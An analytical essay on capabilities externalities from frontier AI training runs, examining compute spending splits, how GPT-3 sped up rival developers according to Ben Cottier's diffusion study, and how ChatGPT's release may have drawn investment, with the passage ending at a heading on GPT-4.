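# Do large training runs by leading AI developers speed up the whole field? The case for and against worry about capabilities externalities

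## What a capabilities externality is and how a large training run could cause one

A capabilities externality occurs when one project speeds up general AI capabilities across the whole field and the resulting risks fall on people outside the project. The idea matters most for frontier developers, the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train models at or near the highest available capability. When one of them spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, its rivals may learn from the result, copy it, or raise more money to match it. Some AI safety researchers consider this harmful and conclude that people worried about AI should avoid such projects. Others think the effect is small, or welcome the faster progress. The disagreement is partly about values, but a good deal of it is about the factual question of how much sooner the field reaches a given capability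 because of one company's very expensive training run.

### Training runs, compute and scaling laws

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a training run, a program feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This stage, called pre-training, covers trillions of tokens. Shorter stages of post-training then turn the text predictor into a usable assistant. One of them, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the model towards answers that people prefer.

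Compute is the amount of arithmetic that training takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). As a rule of thumb, pre-training the usual kind of model takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) covers models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) with up to 13 billion active parameters and up to 5.6 trillion training tokens. A model at the top of both ranges would need about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI progress, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 20 to 115 times as much. A large training run is one that uses close to the most compute anyone has used so far, so the threshold rises over time.

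Developers pay for such runs because of scaling laws, measured regularities that link a model's error to its compute, size and data. In the simplest form

$$L(C) = E + kC^{-\alpha}$$

where L is the prediction error, C the compute, E a floor that no amount of compute removes, and k and α constants that researchers fit to measurements. With α at 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the error above the floor, and a hundred times removes about 21%. The returns are meagre per dollar but predictable. OpenAI has historically raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, as Epoch AI notes, with GPT-5 as the exception.

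The formula also explains why a developer does so much work before the big run. In a scaling sweep, it trains a series of small models at different sizes, fits a curve to the results, and uses the curve to estimate how well a far larger model should perform. It also runs exploratory experiments to test whether a new method or data source helps at all. The final run produces the model that customers use and tests whether the curve holds. It also shows what the model can do, since a forecast of average prediction error does not identify which tasks will suddenly become feasible.

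### How developers divide their compute

The best public estimate of a frontier developer's compute spending covers OpenAI in 2024. Journalists saw figures the company had prepared for investors, which listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users), and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was an accounting charge that spread the actual spending over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, so it doubled that figure and added training compute to get $5 billion for research and development. It then estimated the cost of each final training run. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At $2 an hour, 60,000 chips running for 120 days would cost about $350 million. The final runs of all released models cost roughly $500 million in total,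 a tenth of the R&D figure.

That estimate covers one company in one year, and the investor figures included projections for the last quarter. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeats the analysis for two Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending because of their stock-market listings.

| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs of released models |
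|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that were never released. Nobody outside OpenAI can separate its sweeps from its exploratory experiments. Experiments also tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

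Newer figures are larger but less detailed. Anthropic's IPO prospectus, analysed in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports compute and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use, but the filing does not separate experiments from final runs. Companies could publish that split. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a metric with separate entries for pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal use and outside customers, and rates it fairly feasible because developers probably already track their compute closely. For now, forecasters have to guess, and their guesses differ widely. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) assumes as its baseline that 30% of compute goes to training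 and 70% to all other uses, while an Epoch AI economic model it cites puts training's share at 90% in 2024 and 70% in 2028.

Open developers publish more detail about their compute use, though at a much smaller scale. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, 2026) reports that experiments, failed runs and ablations (runs that remove one ingredient to see what it contributed) took 82.2% of the compute behind Ai2's Olmo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. For Ai2's earlier models, which had far less post-training, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* attributes about a third of the combined impact of development and training to development. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) breaks down the work on Moshi, a speech model, by component. Final training took a much higher share of the compute for Moshi's language model, its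 most standard component, than for the others. This fits the idea that developers need fewer experiments when they follow a known recipe.

If nine-tenths of the money buys knowledge of what works, a rival who gets that knowledge for free could in principle reach the same result for a tenth of the cost. That is the largest possible saving, since some of the spending went into ideas for later models, and a follower still needs engineers who can carry out the recipe. Denain and Wu looked for signs of such savings, which should let companies behind the frontier run fewer experiments and so devote a larger share of their compute to final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's high share depends on one very uncertain estimate for its Hailuo video models. Without those models, the share drops to about 12%, although that figure is a lower bound. Denain and Wu say that estimates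 this uncertain, from only three companies, are weak evidence.

### From safety research to training runs

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it, and which the price does not reflect. Factory smoke is the usual example. Knowledge spillover, which is what other developers learn from a project without paying for it, is normally treated as a benefit, and economists often cite it as a reason to subsidise research. People who worry about capabilities externalities count this spillover as a cost, because they think the knowledge brings danger closer.

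The term originally had a narrower meaning in the AI debate. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) describes a graph with a safety metric on one axis and general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning, and sequential decision-making, on the other. A researcher wants to improve on model A's safety score. Model B scores higher on safety and is no more capable, while model C scores higher on both. Model C's extra capability is the capabilities externality. Work on truthful models can produce one because truthfulness combines honesty, calibration (confidence that matches the odds of being right), and accuracy, and greater accuracy makes a model more capable in general. The paper recommends measuring and reporting both safety and capabilities. It doesn't treat capabilities as good or bad in themselves, but one of its concerns is that work done in the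 name of safety can bring on the risks of AI sooner.

Hendrycks and Mazeika have safety research in mind, where extra capability is a by-product. A company pays for a large training run because it wants the capability, so the externality is the help or pressure that other developers get from the run and the resulting risk to the public. Hendrycks and Mazeika can train two models and compare their scores, but measuring a training run's effect on the field would require knowing when other developers would have reached the same point without it, which benchmarks can't measure.

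### The channels

A run can speed up other developers in at least six ways.

1. Proof that something is possible. In 2024 OpenAI showed that it pays to train a model to reason at length before it answers, and rivals could concentrate on that approach without having the recipe.
2. Published methods. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT series on it.
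3. Shared tools. Meta gave away PyTorch, a software library in which much of the industry writes its training code.
4. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has reported that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, a case that Denain and Wu cite.
5. Staff moves. A group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021 and took their experience of large runs with them.
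6. Investment and rivalry. A visible success draws money into the field, and competitors spend more so as not to fall behind.

Only the last of these requires no transfer of knowledge, and it may have the widest effect. Epoch AI credits OpenAI with launching the boom in AI compute, but estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Others bought or rented the rest, though how much of it they would have bought anyway is disputed. Rivalry also appears in what companies tell investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reads the company's prospectus as a claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, and as a refusal to slow down alone.

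The channels also open at different times. Papers and departing staff can spread what a company learned from its experiments even if it never starts the final run. Distillation needs a finished model that outsiders can query, and most investors respond to a product they can see. Keeping a large model private would therefore close only some of these channels.

### Counterfactual acceleration and replaceability

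Counterfactual acceleration is how much earlier a capability arrives than it would have without a given project. Suppose company A gets a result today from a large training run, twelve months sooner than it would have by a slower route. Company B, working independently, is four months behind. The run puts A twelve months ahead of its own slower route, but that result speeds up the field by at most four months, because B would have reached it by then anyway. The field gains less if A keeps the result secret and others make no use of it in the meantime.

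Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would soon have done the same thing anyway. It is high in the example, but if B had been thirty months behind, the whole twelve months would count.

The acceleration is easy to calculate once we know when B would have reached the result without A, but the date people observe is usually a different one. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* listed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may download) on its index of cyber capabilities, level with where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. The closed models may have brought those capabilities forward by more than that, because the follower may have been so close only by learning from the leader. If B reaches the result in four months only because A announced it, B would have taken longer on its own, and A's run accelerated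 the field by more than four months. An observed lag measures how fast capabilities spread, and heavy copying shortens it. Replaceability is high only when the follower would have reached the result soon with nothing to copy.

When several companies reason in the same way, they can overlook how large their combined effect is. Suppose a third company, C, would independently arrive in ten months. If only A holds back, the field waits four months for B. If only B holds back, there is no delay, because A is first. If both hold back, the field waits ten months for C. Each company can truthfully say that its own contribution is small, four months at most, although the two together account for ten.

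### Harm or benefit

The case for counting acceleration as a harm is that it leaves less time to prepare. Hendrycks and Mazeika write risk, loosely, as hazard times exposure times vulnerability, divided by the ability to cope. Faster progress makes the hazard arrive sooner. The ability to cope depends on safety research, laws, inspectors and institutional habits, and much of that work needs calendar time that money cannot easily replace. Someone who thinks that advanced AI might kill everyone, and that nobody yet knows how to prevent it, will care a great deal about losing even a month.

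Others count the same month as a gain. If AI leads to better medicines, having them a month earlier would save people who would otherwise have died waiting. More capable models also give safety researchers better systems to study, and they can be safer in some respects, since a model that interprets its situation more accurately makes fewer mistakes. Hendrycks and Mazeika grant that capabilities will "eventually be necessary for helping humanity reach its full potential". Some also argue that steady progress now avoids a compute overhang, a buildup of unused compute or techniques that would allow a sudden jump later.

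The two sides can agree on how many months sooner a training run brings a capability and still disagree about how much those months matter, which depends largely on what people would have done with the time. Four extra months matter a lot if regulators and safety researchers are already making progress, but little if they would only start work once the capability had arrived.

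## The GPT-3 run and its effect on other developers

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Training it took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Given a few worked examples in its input, GPT-3 could translate, answer questions or add three-digit numbers without further training. Over the next two years Google, Meta and DeepMind, a London lab owned by Google's parent company, built models of the same kind. Some of them would have done so without GPT-3, but it is hard to say when.

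The most detailed attempt at an answer is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), which Ben Cottier wrote as a fellow at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He examined nine models in depth, including GPT-3, and recorded his findings in a database. He also interviewed or emailed about 30 experts. Roughly 17 of them had worked on large language models, and the rest studied AI governance.

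### Definitions and data

Cottier calls a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicts text, took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, and is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters to process every token. Seven of the nine models qualify. The other two, the Chinese PanGu-α and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, came from teams that seem to have aimed for that level but fallen short.

Diffusion, in his usage, happens when one developer acquires something that another already has, such as a trained model, a dataset, code or a method. He looked for four mechanisms:

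- **Open publication:** the original developer makes the thing public, or agrees to its release.
- **Replication:** another developer trains a model from scratch with the same architecture and scores within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks.
- **Incremental research:** another developer changes an existing method slightly and gets something as good or better.
- **Multiple discovery:** two developers reach the same result independently.

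Multiple discovery matters a great deal for replaceability, though it is not really diffusion. Cottier found no cases of theft, leaks or espionage, so he left them out, but a successful theft would probably have stayed secret.

In the notes to his database, Cottier calls it a work in progress, with most cells empty and sources that are not always the most reliable. He got information directly from developers of only three of the nine models (GPT-NeoX-20B, Gopher and BLOOM), so many of the numbers below are his own estimates. The 90% intervals around them express his confidence, not sampling error.

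He also chose GPT-3 partly because it had drawn so much publicity and influenced so much later research. That makes sense for studying how a technology spreads, but it also means that GPT-3 probably affected other developers more than a typical large training run does.

### When other developers caught up

| Model | Developer | Event | Months after the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | Training finished, December 2020 | 7 |
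| HyperCLOVA | Naver (South Korea) | Public announcement, May 2021 | 12 |
| PaLM | Google | Google had a model better than GPT-3 | about 18 (estimate) |
| OPT-175B | Meta | Publication, May 2022 | 23 |

Gopher was probably the first model to outperform GPT-3. DeepMind finished training it seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but OpenAI had probably finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, so the gap between the ends of training was about 14 months. The public learned of Gopher only in December 2021.

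OPT-175B was an explicit attempt to copy GPT-3, and Meta let researchers apply for its weights (the trained parameters). Its accuracy was about 2% lower than GPT-3's on average over 14 benchmarks, just inside Cottier's limit for a replication. Cottier later said in a reply to readers' comments that he "probably would not have classed OPT-175B as a successful replication". By that stricter standard, nobody had publicly replicated GPT-3 by May 2022, so 23 months is only a minimum for how long replication took.

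The 23 months are also a poor measure of how long copying takes. Meta needed an estimated 78 days to produce the trained model, including 33 days of training. Most of the 23 months passed before Meta started, while the necessary compute became cheaper and better tools appeared.

Almost none of the other developers that followed GPT-3 tried to copy it exactly. Cottier identified nine GPT-3-like models that incremental research produced before OPT-175B. Researchers get more credit for a larger model, or one in another language, than for a replica. These models matter more than OPT-175B to the question of acceleration because they include work by the developers most able to advance the frontier.

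### What GPT-3 and its replica cost

Cottier's cost estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets, are as follows.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, with experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Total compute cost fell by a factor of about eight in two years. Better chips, rather than knowledge spillover, could explain most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100 chips, while Meta used the newer A100, which cost about the same to rent in 2022 and could be up to six times as efficient for this work. Cottier later added that Meta reported using 47% of its chips' theoretical speed, against 21% for OpenAI. Some of that improvement may well have come from methods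 that others had published.

OpenAI published GPT-3's hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training, such as how strongly each error changes the model. Rethink Priorities estimates that such disclosure saves 8% of the total compute needed for a replication, with a range of 1% to 20%. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, took its settings from GPT-3 and saved perhaps a month.

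This 8% is far below the 90% that a follower could in principle save if most R&D spending buys knowledge that leaks out, but it covers only the settings. Meta also knew before it spent anything that a model of this size would work and be worth having, and a replication budget doesn't include what it would have cost to find that out.

### What held followers back

Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and data for a GPT-3-like model. Cottier concludes that they lacked the insight that such models are very useful and improve predictably with scale. Other developers had more practical problems, the biggest of which was getting enough compute.

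A final training run of this kind cost between $1 million and $10 million. Cottier estimates that an average project spent 16 times as much on total compute as on the team's salaries (3 to 81 times). Collecting the raw text for GPT-3 cost about $660,000, a small sum by comparison. EleutherAI tried to replicate GPT-3 with free chips from CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted to test its hardware. EleutherAI could not get enough chips, and its largest model had 20 billion parameters. BLOOM, an open-weight model from a collaboration led by the company Hugging Face, needed about €3 million in support from French research agencies. Cottier is 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model of those two years came from an AI company with more than $10 million or a collaboration with one.

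Expertise came next. GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the largest-memory A100 chip holds 80. Engineers have to split the model, putting different layers on different chips and dividing single layers among several. They also run copies of the split model on different batches of text and keep the copies synchronized. A fault anywhere can spoil a run that costs millions. Cottier thinks a team needs at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion parameters or more.

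Money can replace some of that skill. Using a rough model, Cottier estimates that only a leading lab could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022 with about $2 million for all its compute, but that four people with two years' experience between them could have done it with $10 million, because they could afford failed attempts and wasted chip time. He is 70% confident in this, and the budgets are uncertain by a factor of about three in either direction.

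Developers with enough money and engineers could act almost at once on the news that scaling works, while others could do little with it. Any effect GPT-3 had on the pace of frontier development therefore came mostly through the few companies that could already afford large training runs.

### Publicity

Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3 first among the factors that helped other developers follow it, sponsored compute second and open-source training tools third. Sponsored compute and open-source tools mainly helped groups that were behind, while publicity could also motivate developers that were already able to train such a model but had no reason to spend the money.

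OpenAI wrote the GPT-3 paper to avoid hype and skipped the blog post that usually accompanies its major results. For about six weeks after the paper came out, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak. They rose sharply in mid-July 2020, when people with early access through OpenAI's API (an interface that lets outside programs send text to the model) began posting examples of what it could do. Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, collected about 63,000 tweets from that month and found that the most popular ones showed GPT-3 writing working computer code.

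So OpenAI could probably have trained the model and published the paper without causing most of the public excitement. It is much less clear whether that would have made any difference to DeepMind or Google, since their researchers read papers and sometimes hear about unpublished work. Cottier says he is very uncertain whether the hype influenced the leading developers, and he could not separate its effect from the effects of the paper or inside knowledge. I think publicity's first place in the ranking is weak evidence about those two companies.

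### The diffusion cascade

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights or training software, but other people published many of the pieces needed to build something similar. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, in which the spread of tools, datasets, smaller models and technical details speeds up the spread of the closed model. He rates software tools as the most important driver (5 out of 5), followed by the details that accumulate over many papers (4), then smaller open models and open datasets (3 each).

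His main example is Megatron-LM, a set of programs for splitting a large model across many chips. Nvidia first released it in September 2019 along with a language model based closely on GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. In April 2021 Nvidia's researchers and their colleagues explained how to combine several ways of splitting a model so that training could run on thousands of chips, which was the kind of information OpenAI had left out. Meta used the code for OPT-175B and the Israeli company AI21 Labs used it for Jurassic-1-Jumbo, as did the teams behind BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B for their models. Sid Black, the largest contributor to GPT-NeoX-20B, found the software frustrating to extend but told Cottier it was "really fast".

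Rethink Priorities estimates that a lack of open code delayed EleutherAI by two months (one to six months) and Meta by two weeks (one to six weeks). Google and DeepMind mostly used internal tools, so Megatron-LM did little to help the developers closest to OpenAI.

It is hard to say how much of this cascade GPT-3 caused. Nvidia released the first version of the code eight months before the GPT-3 paper, and because it sells chips, it has its own reasons to make large models easier to train. GPT-3's success presumably gave more people a reason to use and improve the code, but Cottier has no estimate of that effect.

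### Was GPT-3 eleven months early?

To judge how far GPT-3 ran ahead of expectations, Cottier combined three estimates of when the field would otherwise have expected a comparable model.

| Basis of the estimate | Months after the actual date | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average trends in training compute | 25 | 30% |
| Upper range of the trend for language models | 2 | 50% |
| Opinion of one researcher | 12 | 20% |

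$$0.3 \times 25 + 0.5 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 12 = 10.9$$

This gives his figure of 11 months, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17.

The 25 months come from five trend lines through Epoch AI's data on earlier models. Cottier extended each line until it reached GPT-3's compute and took a weighted average of the dates. But these lines follow average notable models, and GPT-3 was one of the most expensive of its time. Cottier acknowledges the problem, which is why the estimate gets only 30%. Without it, the other two give

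$$\frac{0.5 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 12}{0.7} \approx 4.9$$

or about 5 months. This is arithmetic on Cottier's inputs, not a result that he reports. The same arithmetic gives about 20 months if one drops the upper-range estimate instead. The headline figure depends heavily on which comparison one trusts.

I find the upper-range estimate the most relevant, though it is crude. Cottier saw that language models fairly commonly used ten times as much compute as the trend, so he looked for the date when the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute, which was July 2020. Google's chatbot Meena, from January 2020, had already used about a third as much compute as GPT-3, which suggests that a run of GPT-3's size was close to feasible.

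The researcher, who had trained language models at an AI safety lab, thought GPT-3 "probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year earlier". Cottier turned this guess about GPT-3's effect on rivals into an estimate of when people expected such a model. GPT-3 being ahead of the trend also doesn't by itself show that it sped up the field, since another developer might have been about to move ahead of the trend too.

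### Two estimates of six months

Cottier gives two further estimates for different questions, and both happen to have a central value of six months and a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

One estimate concerns how replaceable OpenAI's work was. Cottier thinks that if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor its January 2020 paper on scaling laws, another developer would have built a model with GPT-3's capabilities, or discovered the scaling laws behind it, after about six months.

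The other estimate, of GPT-3's influence, is closer to a measure of the capabilities externality. Cottier thinks that knowing about GPT-3 brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work on scaling up language models by about six months.

The two estimates match because Cottier took the silence estimate from the influence estimate, so their agreement isn't extra evidence for either. For the influence estimate, he started from the 11 months and lowered it after comments from three people who had worked on language models. One of them was the researcher whose "about a year" had already gone into the 11 months, so that opinion counts twice. Cottier also widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about DeepMind's and Google's plans.

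The two figures are also in tension. DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after the GPT-3 paper. If the news of GPT-3 saved DeepMind six months, Gopher would otherwise have been finished 13 months after the paper. The silence estimate should then be closer to 13 months than six, unless another developer would have built a comparable model before DeepMind. Thirteen months is well inside the stated interval, so this doesn't refute the estimate, but it shows that the evidence only loosely constrains the central value.

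The evidence that GPT-3 influenced other developers is better than the evidence for how many months it sped them up. Naver announced the next GPT-3-like model a year later. Cottier estimates that such a project takes less than a year, so most followers probably started after seeing GPT-3. A rival might have had a similar model almost ready and held it back to avoid looking second. Cottier puts the chance of this below 50%, because he would have expected an improved version to appear within six months, and none did.

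DeepMind's scaling of language models is the hardest to attribute to OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher and the last author of the Gopher paper, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. He told Cottier that colleagues there began scaling up language models soon afterwards, months before the GPT-3 paper, to use them in alignment research. He also said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push", so it probably sped up work that DeepMind had already begun. Irving didn't estimate the size of the push, and it's unclear whether he meant the effect of rumours, the paper or the later publicity.

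His account does not clearly show independent discovery either. The scale-up he described began after he arrived from OpenAI, so OpenAI's earlier work may have contributed to DeepMind's early start.

Google seems to have been further than DeepMind from building a model like GPT-3. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who worked on language models, told Cottier that GPT-3 was "impressive from an engineering point of view" but not surprising. She thought Google clearly had the resources to build such a model before OpenAI did, but she did not know whether Google would have made it a priority. Google took 18 months to reach PaLM, while DeepMind took seven to reach Gopher, which is consistent with Google having paid less attention to scaling. GPT-3 may therefore have saved Google more time than it saved DeepMind, and a single estimate for both companies does not show this difference.

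A handful of recollections is not enough to establish what DeepMind or Google would have done without GPT-3, or whether a six-month head start on one model lasts. Internal budgets and project plans from 2019 and 2020 could settle some of this. A company that builds its first large model six months sooner may still have to wait for the same new chips before it builds the next one.

A single case also cannot show how much such effects vary between runs. Cottier guessed that if the GPT-3 case did not generalise at all, the probabilities he gave for his broader claims would change by 20 percentage points on average.

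### Delayed publication

OpenAI and DeepMind both delayed publishing their results. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 seven months before it published. He allows three months for testing the model and writing the paper, which leaves a delay of four months. The gap for DeepMind's Gopher was 12 months, so the same allowance leaves a delay of nine months.

Caution seems to have been part of the reason these papers came out late. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that the company delayed the GPT-3 paper partly because of worries about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can). Irving said DeepMind withheld Gopher's weights, code and data to limit the spread of things that could cause harm, and Cottier suspects DeepMind published the Gopher paper late for the same reason.

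Rethink Priorities thinks both delays probably slowed diffusion significantly, but does not estimate by how many months. I expect the GPT-3 delay set leading rivals back by well under four months. By Cottier's dates, the GPT-3 paper could have been ready in January 2020, the month OpenAI published its scaling laws paper. Anyone at DeepMind or Google who read the scaling laws paper closely could already see the argument for a much larger model, though not yet a working example.

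The delay also made people at OpenAI nervous. The senior staff member described the strain of waiting, knowing another lab might publish first. But no other developer announced a comparable model for a year after GPT-3. Cottier thinks it plausible that OpenAI published earlier than it needed to in order to be first, though he says he lacks the evidence to be confident.

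## The ChatGPT release and its effect through investment and rivalry

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it already had a stronger model. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, recalls in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that GPT-4 had finished training around August, while ChatGPT ran on the older GPT-3.5. Google's alarm that December was therefore a response to a free chat interface for OpenAI's second-best model. The effect of GPT-3's publicity was hard to separate from the effect of its training run, but ChatGPT comes closer to isolating the effect of a release.

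It is an imperfect test, because GPT-3.5 was considerably more capable than the GPT-3 of 2020. But programmers could already use similar models through OpenAI's API, and those models had not attracted comparable attention.

OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to become so popular. Brockman told Stratechery that the company had to pay about 200 people to test it before the launch. He mainly wanted to try out the servers and software before GPT-4 went public in March 2023. Some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, according to a press account that the programmer and blogger Willison (2023) quotes. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

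These bad guesses suggest that another company might not have released a similar chatbot soon if OpenAI hadn't. If OpenAI's own staff expected so little demand, a rival with a similar chatbot had no obvious commercial reason to release it quickly.

### How Google and Microsoft reacted

Grant and Metz reported in *The New York Times*, based on an internal memo and an audio recording, that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had disrupted the work of many groups to respond to the threat from ChatGPT. According to Business Insider's *Google's management has reportedly issued a 'code red' amid the rising popularity* (2022), Pichai moved some teams to AI products. Business Insider's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* (2023) adds that Google asked its two founders for help. Both Business Insider stories relay the *Times*'s reporting, so the three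 accounts don't independently confirm each other.

Google had a reason to be slow in releasing a chatbot. It earns its money from advertisements beside search results, and Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee, told Grant and Metz that people who get a perfect answer won't click on any ads. Once OpenAI offered direct answers for free, Google could no longer protect its advertising by keeping its chatbot private.

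Pichai has since said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). He added that it still had many problems at the time. Pichai has an interest in making Google look close behind, but he knew its plans better than any outsider. If he is right, ChatGPT brought Google's product forward by a few months. The effect on Google's research could have been much smaller, since engineers can rush out a chatbot without training a better model.

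The reports also don't show how much Google's response added to AI research. Moving a team from maps to language models adds to it, but moving a team from one language model to another may add very little, and the reports don't distinguish between these moves.

ChatGPT's effect on Microsoft is harder to judge. Microsoft launched a related chatbot in its Bing search engine in early 2023, but its partnership with OpenAI was older than ChatGPT, so at least part of that launch would probably have happened anyway. ChatGPT's success may have made Microsoft move faster or spend more, but the launch alone doesn't show by how much.

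### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

The most explicit attempt to estimate this speed-up in units of time is an argument in the comments under a blog post. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, had defended that research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). A commenter whom Christiano calls Oliver replied that ChatGPT alone was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and he credited RLHF with most of that. Both men had positions to defend, since Christiano had helped develop the method and Oliver had been arguing for two years that it would make AI easier to sell.

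Christiano thought that RLHF mattered much less than the fact that ChatGPT was a conversational assistant that ordinary people could easily reach, and that OpenAI could have had much the same success by training on good example dialogues. He also called the $10 billion unreasonable. Oliver then showed where the number came from:

1. Companies would invest $200–500 billion in AI in 2023, about $100 billion of it in startups and other new organisations and the rest inside large companies such as Google.
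2. That total varies by about 50% depending on market conditions and on how well products sell.
3. Products account for half of the variation, or $50–125 billion.
4. ChatGPT would have to explain 8–20% of the product-related part to be worth $10 billion, which seemed plausible for the most successful AI product so far.

Every number in the list is a guess. Another commenter thought the total was far too high and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies. Adding Oliver's $100 billion for startups gives $150 billion, of which $10 billion would be nearly 7%. A smaller total also makes it harder to believe that one product moved $10 billion.

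Christiano's first objection was that if ChatGPT got this much credit, and GPT-3, the transformer and everything else got credit on the same scale, the effects would add up to far more than the variation they were meant to explain. He later noticed that this doesn't follow, because the variances of independent causes add up while their effects do not. If yearly investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, there is room for a hundred independent causes that each move it by $10 billion, since

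$$100 \times (\$10\text{ billion})^2 = (\$100\text{ billion})^2$$

Once Christiano saw how broadly Oliver defined AI investment, he was willing to accept an increase of $10 billion on a base of $200–500 billion, or 2–5%. He guessed that this would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year.

Christiano gave no formula, but a simple one comes close to his figures:

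$$\text{weeks gained} \approx e \times g \times T$$

Here g is the proportional increase in investment, T is the number of weeks it lasts, and e is the percentage by which progress speeds up for each 1% of extra investment. The value of e should be below 1, because ten thousand engineers don't work ten times as fast as a thousand. With e at 0.4, a 2–5% increase gains 0.4 to 1 week if it lasts one year, and 0.8 to 2.1 weeks if it lasts two. The value of 0.4 is chosen to fit his guesses and has no other support.

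His estimate for the whole effect of withholding ChatGPT was somewhat higher, at one to four weeks. Oliver's was 8 to 16.

### Why the two estimates differ

By this point the two agreed on the amount of money, at least for the sake of argument. Most of their remaining disagreement was about what the money would buy.

Oliver expected much of the $10 billion to go directly into pursuing AGI, while most AI investment pays for applications. He had long guessed that a dollar spent on applications speeds up AGI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research, and he gave the ChatGPT money a multiplier of 3 to 5. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by this gives 3 to 10 weeks. Oliver raised the estimate to 8 to 16 weeks because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had drastically changed the race between companies, and because investment tends to attract more investment.

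The multiplier depends on what share of the new money went into AGI research and what share of all AI investment was already going there. Nobody in the exchange estimated either share. If Oliver's ten-to-one ratio is right, the multiplier is as follows.

| Share of all AI investment that goes to AGI research | Multiplier if half the new money does | Multiplier if all of it does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9 | 5.3 |
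| 25% | 1.7 | 3.1 |

A range of 3 to 5 is reasonable if AGI research was a small part of AI investment and most of the new money that ChatGPT attracted went to it. The reports from Google only partly support this, because they describe Pichai telling teams to build products. But a chatbot that competes with ChatGPT needs a strong model, so some of the product money presumably paid for training one.

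The number of new competitors worried Oliver most, but his total gives it no separate figure and includes it only through the small chance of a drastic change. He thought Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the leading AI labs, and that regulation would be harder to pass once both were committed to AI. Another commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that cost their smaller rivals more, and that sudden progress might turn the public in favour of regulation. A change in timelines doesn't capture this part of the dispute, which is about how dangerous the race is, because a new competitor could make the race more reckless without bringing AGI forward.

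### Would GPT-4 have done the same?

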